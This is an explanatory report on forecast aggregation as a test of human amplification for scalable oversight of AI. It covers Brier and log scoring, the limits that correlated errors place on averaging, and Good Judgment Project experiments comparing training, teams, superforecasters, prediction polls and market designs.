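# The track record of forecast aggregation and the limits of human amplification

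## What is human amplification, and why test it on forecasts?

Human amplification means improving a person's judgment by organising help from other people, tools or AI. In AI safety, it is one way to address the problem of supervising capable models. Developers train language models partly through human feedback, in which people compare or grade a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only if the graders can tell good answers from bad ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that human feedback may become unreliable once a model surpasses the people meant to supervise it.

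Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. The overseer is the person or group that must judge whether an AI system's outputs or actions are acceptable, and may lack either the attention or the ability to do so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the problem, one for each shortage. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) treat human attention as scarce and ask how to use it well. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) consider AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the work requires. Hiring more reviewers eases a shortage of attention, but it is much less obvious that it helps with a shortage of ability. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

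### Amplification as a training method

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) formalized the idea of strengthening the overseer. In its scheme, a human expert, H, trains an AI system, X. To answer a hard question, H breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X and combines the answers. Together, H and the copies of X form the amplified human, which the paper writes as Amplifyᴴ(X). For instance, to compare two designs for a city's transit system, H might ask separately about cost, usefulness and possible risks, then weigh the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts.

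X then learns to predict what the amplified human would answer. At first X answers at random and can't help H, so it can learn only the answers H can reach alone. Once X has learned those, H can use it for parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the new answers, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification more loosely, as a human answering a question with access to a model.

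The method assumes that a human coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human in their experiments, so they did not test this with people. They supported the assumption with the everyday observation that human organisations often outperform individuals. They also argued that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from the improved answers and start the next round from a higher level. A human panel has no comparable series of rounds, so the size of its single gain matters much more.

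Human amplification in the broad sense also includes arrangements that involve no AI training, and it can take three routes. The first is pooling, in which many people judge the same question and a formula or a market combines their answers. The second is task-splitting, in which each person or model handles a part and someone assembles the result. The third is AI help, in which the overseer keeps the whole question but works with a model's search results, criticisms or arguments. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use the term "amplified oversight" for the challenge of combining humans and AI in this way. Real schemes mix the routes. Christiano's method splits the task and has AI answer the parts, while the scheme in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) leaves the task whole and divides the supervision among experts in different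 fields, none of whom could verify the whole answer alone.

Researchers have tried task-splitting and AI help directly on oversight problems. The rest of this report is about pooling, because it has a long record of scored results, and the best part of that record comes from forecasting.

### Why forecasting is a good test

Forecasters answer a question by estimating the probability of a future event under criteria fixed in advance. A typical question on the forecasting platform Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before March 15, 2026. When the date arrives, the question resolves and every forecast gets a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster. Overseers seldom have an outcome to check their judgments against. In Christiano and colleagues' example, someone who judges a transit design would have to wait about ten years to see how it turned out.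 The same paper lists long-term prediction among the tasks for which unaided people cannot supply a good training signal, so forecasting is a fair stand-in for the problem amplification is supposed to solve.

Forecasting also allows a direct comparison between people, crowds and machines. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put 200 questions to members of the public, expert forecasters and language models before anybody knew the answers, so the models could not have memorised them. Metaculus ran a similar comparison in spring 2026, when ten of its Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, answered the same 99 questions as competing AI bots. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. By 2026 AI had roughly drawn level with the best human panels on both tests, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's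 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Researchers can therefore use forecasting to study pooled human judgment beside AI systems of about the same skill, which is roughly the level at which oversight begins to get difficult.

Much of the evidence on people comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced 482 resolved questions over four seasons. In an experiment reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the project randomly assigned forecasters to different systems, and more than 2,400 people made forecasts on 261 events. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article on the competition, the project beat the simple average of the crowd through training against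 cognitive biases, incentives for careful thinking, elite teams and better aggregation algorithms. Each of these is a way of amplifying human judgment, and the resulting forecasts were scored for accuracy.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems for pooling forecasts that recur throughout this literature. In one, a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. If one person says 40% and another says 10%, the simple average is 25%. Some polls keep forecasters apart, and others let them share information in teams.

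In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who think that figure is wrong have a reason to bet against it, and their bets move the price.

Superforecasters are people who finished a season of the Good Judgment Project in the top 2% of their condition, the type of market or poll in which they competed. The project then invited them to work in elite groups the following season. They earned the label through their accuracy, regardless of job title or credentials. Metaculus's Pro forecasters are a different group.

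### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Researchers use two versions of this scale, which are easy to confuse. Karger and colleagues use the one just described, which runs from 0 to 1. The Good Judgment Project adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so its scores run from 0 to 2. The 70% forecast then scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and a permanent 50% scores 0.50. For yes/no questions, halving a score on the 0-to-2 scale converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. A score of 0.16 corresponds to a forecast of 60% for an event that happens if the scale runs to 1, but about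 72% if it runs to 2.

The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Not every plausible scoring rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score equals the probability they placed on the actual result. If they forecast the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1 where lower scores are better, the honest forecast averages about 0.139 and the exaggerated one about 0.153.

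A single average score combines two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens about one time in five. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can have one skill without the other. In a 2025 Metaculus tournament, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved "no". Anyone who answered 20% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question, and would have scored 0.16 on the scale to 1, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Similarly, an overseer who knows that one output in fifty is faulty, and gives each output a 2% chance of being faulty, is calibrated but no help in finding the faulty ones.

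The Brier score combines these two parts: it equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the questions. In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, the pooled forecasts of superforecasters in team polls scored 0.009 − 0.44 + 0.61 = 0.18, on the scale from 0 to 2. The larger crowd of ordinary forecasters in team polls scored 0.008 − 0.37 + 0.61 = 0.25. (Atanasov and colleagues' headline scores are lower because they give credit for near misses on questions whose answers have a natural order.) Calibration was almost identical, and all of the superforecasters' advantage came from telling likely events from unlikely ones. Because of the uncertainty term, an easy set of questions improves everyone's score, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between Brier scores from different sets.

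Metaculus instead bases its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, the same move worsens the score only from 0.980 to 0.998 when the event does not happen.

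Metaculus compares two forecasters or teams with a head-to-head score, which is one side's log score minus the other's, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the questions. If an event happens, a team that said 70% scores about 15 points against a team that said 60%. A score of zero means the two sides were equally accurate. For small gaps, one point means the better side put about 1% more probability, in relative terms, on the actual outcome. The score works in much the same way for numeric questions, but uses the height of a probability curve instead of a single probability.

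### Three limits that are easy to confuse

With scores like these, we can ask where pooling stops helping. People who say a crowd has "reached its limit" may mean any of three things, and a small invented example shows how much they can differ.

Suppose that an event seems 50% likely before anyone investigates. Ann finds one clue and Ben finds another, and either clue alone would justify a forecast of 70%. If the clues do not overlap, a person who knew both should multiply the odds, 7 to 3 times 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. But Ann and Ben know only one clue each, so both forecast 70%, and their average is also 70%. Adding a thousand people who have each found one of the same two clues leaves the average at 70%. A third clue of the same strength is in a public database that nobody in the crowd has opened. With all three clues, the right forecast is about 93%, and the remaining 7%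 is uncertainty that nobody could have removed at the time.

The 70% marks the limit of pooling for this crowd and this formula, the point past which more forecasters of the same kind add almost nothing. The 84% is what these people could have reached if someone had combined all their knowledge perfectly. The 93% is the limit of predictability, which no forecaster could beat with the information then available. (A more extreme forecast is not better in itself. It is better here because the clues justify it.)

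Only the limit of pooling is easy to observe. Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of two superforecaster teams, then three, and so on up to all ten. Two teams, or 24 to 28 people, scored 0.176 on the scale to 2, where lower is better. All 139 people scored 0.166, so using roughly five times as many forecasters improved the score by 6%.

A crowd can reach a plateau like that while still knowing things its forecasts don't reflect. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade on geopolitical events and also state their beliefs. Combining the stated beliefs with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the traders knew things that their trading had not brought into the price. It is hard to say how much more a perfect combination would have extracted. In *Aggregating predictions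 from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) found no established theory of how to combine experts' opinions, so there is no agreed benchmark for a perfect combination. The limit of predictability is even harder to determine, because we can't tell how probable an event was from whether it happened.

If a crowd is close to the limit of predictability, no AI system can do much better on those questions. If an AI system beats the crowd's average but not the best forecast that could be made from what its members jointly know, an overseer could close the gap with a better method of pooling. But if the AI system uses facts or inferences that nobody in the crowd had, the overseer can't recover them with any formula for combining the crowd's answers.

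## Why does pooling help, and why must the gain level off?

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average them. If squared error is the measure of accuracy, as it is in the Brier score, one short equation gives the exact gain. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write it out for yes/no questions and credit it to a 1994 paper on neural networks by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby:

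squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − spread of their forecasts

The spread is the mean squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose one forecaster says 0.6, another says 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. Their average forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is 0.0225 lower. This gain equals the spread, because both forecasts lie 0.15 from the average. If the event had not happened, the mean squared error would have been 0.585 and the average forecast's squared error 0.5625, again a gain of 0.0225. The gain is the same whatever happens because the spread depends only on the forecasts.

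*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the equation in a few lines. Each member's error is the error of the average plus the member's own distance from the average. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part and a cross term. The cross term vanishes when we take the mean over all members, because the distances above the average cancel those below it. The members' mean squared error is therefore the squared error of the average plus the spread.

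The spread can't be negative, so an average never scores worse than its members do on average. Many people expect it to score no better. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at film screenings and missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how far the committee's averaged forecast would miss, 67 answered 30, the mean of the five members' errors. The average would do that badly only if all five erred in the same direction on every film, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

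Probabilities are slightly different. The outcome of a yes/no question counts as 0 or 1, so every forecaster errs on the same side and the errors don't cancel in that sense. Averaging helps because squared error penalizes a large miss more than proportionately. It wouldn't help if the score were simply the distance from the outcome, because the forecasters at 0.6 and 0.9 would miss by 0.25 on average, and so would their pooled forecast. The log score, which Metaculus uses, also rewards averaging. The two forecasters have a mean score of −0.308, while a forecast of 0.75 scores −0.288.

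More disagreement makes a better crowd only for a given level of individual accuracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the social scientist Scott Page for arguing that large diversity implies small error. Spread and individual error can rise together. If the forecaster at 0.6 moves to 0.2, the spread grows more than fivefold, to 0.1225, but the members' mean error grows to 0.325, and the error of the average more than triples, to 0.2025. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists in the United States. When the forecasts varied more, the crowd's error tended to be larger. A plausible reason is that hard questions both divide forecasters and mislead them.

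### How shared errors limit the gain

The equation describes a single question, but the effect of adding forecasters depends on how their errors are related over many questions. Suppose that n forecasters have errors that average zero, with the same variance s² for each forecaster and the same correlation r between every pair. If r is 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, all forecasters make the same error on every question.

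The variance of the sum of the n errors has two ingredients: n individual variances of s², and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance for the average:

variance of the average's error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

We can split each forecaster's error into a shared part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged.

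If the forecasters were independent, the variance would be s²/n. The correlated group is therefore as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. When r is positive, that number approaches 1/r as the group grows and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation (r) | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth | An unlimited crowd is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
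| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten people are worth 2.7 independent forecasters, and the next ninety add about half of one.

The classic treatment of this limit is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They modeled the errors of several information sources as draws from a joint probability distribution, and paid most attention to the multivariate normal case, in which each error and any weighted sum of the errors follow a bell curve. They chose this case because the mathematics is tractable and they thought it would often be a reasonable approximation. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Even an unlimited supply of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

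Real forecasters differ in accuracy, and some pairs have more in common than others, but the formula still holds on average. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the mean squared errors of every possible group of a given size from a pool of forecasters. They proved that this average follows the formula exactly if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by that variance. The proof doesn't require normal errors or equal correlations. The best and worst groups of the same size can still perform very differently.

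The formula also shows how quickly the gain levels off. Averaging can remove at most (1 − r)s², and n forecasters remove a fraction 1 − 1/n of that. Five forecasters therefore get 80% of the possible gain and ten get 90%. The correlation affects the size of the possible gain but not these percentages. Diebold and colleagues calculate that adding an eleventh forecaster reduces the error by only 1.8% as much as adding the second.

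### How correlated are human errors?

Diebold and colleagues also measured how strongly forecast errors were correlated among economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on the forecast horizon, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. A large panel's mean squared error therefore levels off at roughly 80% of a single economist's for growth and 60% for inflation. However many such economists are pooled, their average is no more accurate than that of about 1.25 independent forecasters on growth, or 1.7 on inflation. Diebold and colleagues link the difference to how much economists agree. Simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, while inflation is more complicated and economists approach it in more varied ways.

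These correlations partly reflect shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The economists' errors are the gaps between their forecasts and what happened, so such a shock pushes all their errors in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters, who knew everything that could be known at the time, would have an error correlation of 1. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a crowd shares a blind spot or that it is already near the limit of predictability.

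Other figures for people are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the typical error correlation between members of human crowds at 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, and contrasts it with 0.77 among three older AI models. The human range is far below the economists' figures, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. The tasks that Mannes and colleagues studied included estimating distances and prices, where the answer already exists and no later shock can make everyone wrong at once. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. But that is a correlation between the forecasts rather than their errors, so it would also be high if the managers were all right. There is no single value of r for human judgment because it varies with the kind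 of question.

### When the best member beats the crowd

Doing better than the average member is a low bar, because someone who could pick out the best forecaster might prefer to listen to that person alone. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) allow for this in their definition of a wise crowd. They call a crowd wise if a mean or other weighted combination of its judgments is expected to be closer to the truth than the judgment of one member drawn at random. The draw may favour some members over others, and one that favours skilled members represents a person with some ability to spot expertise.

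A simple average always passes this test if every member is equally likely to be drawn, but it can fail if the draw favours more skilled members. The full paper, *When is a crowd wise?*, concludes that an individual can be expected to beat the simple average only if the draw is almost certain to pick a highly skilled judge, even when the crowd's judgments are biased and correlated. It also shows that there is always some weighting, chosen in advance, that makes the crowd wise.

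A case with two forecasters shows when the better one beats their average. Suppose the better forecaster has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1, the weaker one has a typical error of k, and their errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average has a variance of (1 + k² + 2rk)/4, so the average is more accurate than the better forecaster when k² + 2rk is less than 3. If the errors are uncorrelated, this holds until the weaker forecaster's typical error is about 73% larger than the better one's. The limit falls to 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 11% at 0.8, which is about the level of the growth forecasts. The best member therefore beats the average when the gap in skill is wide, or when the weaker members make the same mistakes as the best member and add their own.

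In practice, the best member of a group is hard to identify. Mannes and colleagues describe a panel of about 50 economists whose forecasts appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation in the next six months.

Adding a weak forecaster can make a group's average less accurate or more accurate, depending on how strongly that person's errors correlate with the others'. Take four forecasters, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others. Their average has an error variance of 0.475. A fifth person joins, whose typical error is 50% larger. If this person's errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's, the variance of the new average rises to 0.538. If they are unrelated to the others', it falls to 0.394. For the same reason, a panel of less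 skilled but more independent judges can beat a panel of more skilled ones who think alike, a result that Mannes and colleagues credit to a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth.

One compromise is to average only the few people with the best records. Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. Groups of three to six judges, chosen for past accuracy, consistently beat the single judge with the best record and did at least as well as the whole panel. Finding some of the better judges is also easier than finding the best one. As the arithmetic above shows, averaging a handful of people already gives most of the possible benefit, so leaving out the weakest does little harm. The method needs track records that predict future accuracy, which aren't always available.

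*When is a crowd wise?* finds that crowds do best when their members' judgments systematically differ as much as possible, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. This is better than independence, since averaging two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as averaging four independent ones. It is hard to extend to a large group, because two people who both err in the opposite direction from a third must err in the same direction as each other. If every pair in a group of n people has the same correlation, that correlation can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.1 for a group of eleven.

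### Why the limit on averaging is not a limit on knowledge

Besides making different errors, forecasters know different things, and averaging does not add up their knowledge, as the case of Ann and Ben showed. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses an example to show why it can be hard to do better than averaging. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters must give the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each has seen one flip of the drawn coin, which came up heads.

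Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds that the coin is two-headed begin at 1 to 1. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so seeing heads doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. Both forecasters therefore say 2/3. If they watched different flips, someone who knew about both should double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, and say 4/5. If they watched the same flip, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer remains 2/3. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the right answer is 2/3 or 4/5.

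With ten forecasters the difference is much larger. If all ten saw heads on separate flips, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, but their average is still 67%. Their forecasts have zero spread, so averaging gains nothing, even though their combined evidence is nearly conclusive. The average can also point the wrong way. Suppose nine people see heads and one sees tails. The one who saw tails knows the coin is fair and says 0%. The other nine say 67%, so the average is 60%.

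The formula for correlated errors applies here too. Over many repetitions of this game, a lone forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.167, and forecasters who watch separate flips have an error correlation of 2/3. Averaging ten of them reduces the error to 0.117. Averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.111, which makes the whole group equivalent to 1.5 independent forecasters by the measure used in the table. Applying Bayes' rule to the same ten flips reduces the error to 0.0005.

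The errors in this game are correlated because each person rightly remains unsure about the same coin, even though nobody has made a mistake or shares a source with anyone else. Averaging preserves that caution, but someone who knows that the flips were separate can remove it. If all ten people had instead relied on one faulty report of a flip, the error would be in the evidence, and no way of combining the forecasts would remove it. Clemen and Winkler's limit is of this second kind because it applies to the information that the sources contain, not just to their average.

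Satopää and colleagues name two benchmarks for pooling methods. The "oracular aggregator" combines all the information the forecasters used, as the 84% forecast did for Ann and Ben. The "revealed aggregator" is the best forecast possible from the stated probabilities alone. It generally does worse, because a probability is a very compressed summary of what a person knows. An average can fall short of both, and tends to be too close to 50% even when every member is perfectly calibrated. One reason, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that people allow for their own ignorance and can't take into account what the others know. This is the argument for extremising, or pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. How far to push it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

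Even when we know that two forecasters' information doesn't overlap, their probabilities alone may not be enough to find the right combined forecast. A second example from Satopää and colleagues, with numbers added, shows why. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely. One forecaster learns that the situation is A or B, and the other learns that it is A or C. Neither clue makes the other more or less likely, but together they show that the situation is A. If the event has a 50% chance in A and a 70% chance in both B and C, each forecaster says 60%, and the right combined forecast is 50%. If the chance is instead 90% in A and 30% in both B and C, each forecaster still says 60%, but the right combined forecast is 90%. A formula that uses only the two stated probabilities must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

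## Which works best: markets, teams or selected forecasters?

Stated probabilities leave out much of what forecasters know, so an organiser may gain more by changing how people work than by changing the formula that combines their answers. Forecasters in teams can share evidence as well as probabilities. Traders in a market can bet more when they think they know something others don't, which moves the price further. An organiser can also use only the forecasters with the best records. The Good Judgment Project tried all three methods in one tournament, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

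### The ACE tournament

IARPA's tournament was called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, quote its goal as making intelligence forecasts much more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many analysts' judgments. Five research teams competed, and IARPA scored them against a control group. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers tried to choose questions whose reasonable answers would lie between 10% and 90%. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 1, 2012.

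Good Judgment reported beating the control group by 60% in the first season and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by 30% to 70%. Kokotajlo interprets such percentages as reductions in the Brier score. They compare whole packages of volunteers, training, teamwork and algorithms, so they don't show which ingredient mattered. The project's internal experiments are more useful for identifying that.

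### What training, teamwork and elite groups added

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of the first two seasons, which covered 199 questions. In the first season, the project randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different training and working conditions. Some had no training. Others spent about 45 minutes on either scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, or probability training, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average the available estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

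Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training, and both beat no training. Seeing other people's forecasts also improved accuracy, and discussing the reasons behind them in a team improved it more.

In the second season the project kept the arrangements that had worked best. It also put 60 top performers from the first season into five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for individual forecasts that season on questions that stayed open at least a month.

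| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle of a question's life, people with only training scored 8% better than untrained people working alone, those with only a team scored 18% better, and those with both scored 28% better. Superforecasters' scores, where lower is better, were about a third below those of people with both. Superforecasters were as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. Training helped less consistently than teamwork. In the second season its benefit was statistically significant only in the middle weeks, and in the first week trained teams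 did slightly worse than untrained ones.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so some of these differences could come from picking easier ones. When Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores on each question, the superforecasters still led by a wide margin, and training and teamwork still helped.

None of this guaranteed a better forecast on any particular question. Forecasters were asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without incident. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

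The superforecasters' lead is also hard to interpret. The project put its top performers into elite teams and left no comparable group working alone, so their scores combine the effects of choosing good forecasters and grouping them. The superforecasters also worked much harder than anyone else, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of regular teams. Luck can't explain much of the result. People who had just been lucky in the first season would have slipped back towards the average in the second, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. Kokotajlo reports some slippage from year to year, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status.

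*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, disputes the findings on training and teams. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's underlying ability from a pattern of responses. Once its models controlled for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed. The original experiment assigned training and teams at random, so its finding of lower errors still stands, but the reason for them is less clear. Forecasters may have become better at judging probabilities, or they may have changed when and how they answered. Mellers and colleagues had checked two such habits, the date of the first forecast and the number of updates, and the benefits remained. The explanation may not matter to an organiser who only wants good forecasts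 on similar questions, but it matters to anyone who hopes the skill will carry over to a different task.

### Two ways to run a market

The project also ran prediction markets with play money. Each trader started with $10,000, and a contract paid $100 if the event happened and nothing if it did not. At midnight each day the project took the latest price as the market's forecast.

Its first markets used an order book, as most stock exchanges do. Traders post the prices at which they will buy (bids) or sell (asks), and a trade happens when someone accepts another person's offer. If the best bid is $42 and the best ask is $55, a trader who thinks the event is 50% likely has no attractive offer to accept, and the last price may not change for days. Order books therefore need a steady supply of people who want to trade at the same time.

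The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which replaces the second trader with a program. This automated market maker always offers to buy or sell, and a formula sets its price:

price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought so far, and b sets the market's liquidity. The higher b is, the less a trade of a given size moves the price. Atanasov and colleagues give an example with b at 250, the value the project used. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero and the price is $50. Someone then buys 100 "yes" shares, so y/b is 0.4 and e^0.4 is about 1.492. The new price is $100 × 1.492/(1.492 + 1), or $59.87. Because the price rises gradually during the purchase, the trader pays an average of about $55 a share, or about $5,500 in total.

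If the event happens, the shares pay $10,000 and the trader gains about $4,500. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $5,500. Someone who thinks the probability is 60% should buy until the price reaches about $60, because the next share would cost more than they think it is worth. The trader's profit or loss is proportional to the change they make to the market's log score. Moving the price from 50% to 59.87% improves that score by 0.18 if the event happens, and multiplying 0.18 by 250 and by $100 gives the $4,500. A trader in such a market is therefore in much the same position as a forecaster in a poll with a proper scoring rule, except that the trader is paid for improving on the previous forecast.

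The market maker can lose money because it trades with better-informed people. On a yes/no question that opens at $50, its loss can't exceed $100 × b × ln 2, or about $17,300 in this case. These losses cost the project nothing because the market used play money. But the design limits how much one person can contribute. Even with conclusive evidence, a trader who spent the entire $10,000 on a new question could raise its price only from 50% to about 66%.

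In the third season, Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs. The project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one or the other and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The market maker scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245 on the 0-to-2 scale. The market maker's error was therefore 14% lower, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.024). Both markets received roughly 300 orders per question.

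The order book did worst on questions with few traders, particularly those with fewer than about 100, and nearly tied with the market maker on the busiest questions. It also lagged more early on and had almost caught up by the time a question closed. Traders may be unwilling to tie up money in a contract that pays out months later, and a thin order book then discourages others from trading. These patterns agree with Hanson's reasons for proposing the market maker, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the overall gap, because traders picked their own questions and the correlation between the number of traders and the size of the gap was only 0.17.

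The experiment also helps to explain an earlier result. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the project found that team polls significantly outperformed prediction markets. The polls had a clear advantage when an answer was months away, but almost none in the last few weeks. Those markets used order books, which do badly when an answer is months away, so the polls' lead may reflect the market design rather than an advantage of discussion over betting. A fairer test would use the better market design.

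### Four crowds, one set of questions

Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock ran that test in the fourth season, with 136 questions. They compared markets with team polls, and small elite crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large. Both markets used the automated market maker, and both polls combined forecasts using a weighted and extremised average. Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

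| System | Elite crowd | Ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls | 0.156 (139) | 0.203 (430) |
| Markets | 0.173 (122) | 0.215 (404) |

Selecting better forecasters mattered far more than choosing between markets and polls. Averaged over both systems, the elite crowds scored 0.045 lower than the ordinary ones, a 21% improvement that would almost never occur by chance. Polls scored 0.015 lower than markets, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Both elite crowds beat both ordinary crowds, and a simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat even the best algorithm applied to the ordinary crowd's. On a yes/no question, forecasters would match the ordinary poll's score of 0.203 by always putting 68% on the correct answer, and the elite poll's 0.156 by always putting 72% on it.

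The elite market, like the elite poll, did better than its ordinary counterpart because of better discrimination (0.43 against 0.38 for the markets, where higher is better). Its calibration error was slightly worse, at 0.021 against 0.011, because its prices stayed too close to 50%. When the researchers extremised those prices by the same amount as the elite poll's forecasts, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Most of the poll's small lead over the market could therefore reflect this easily corrected bias rather than a difference in what the two groups knew.

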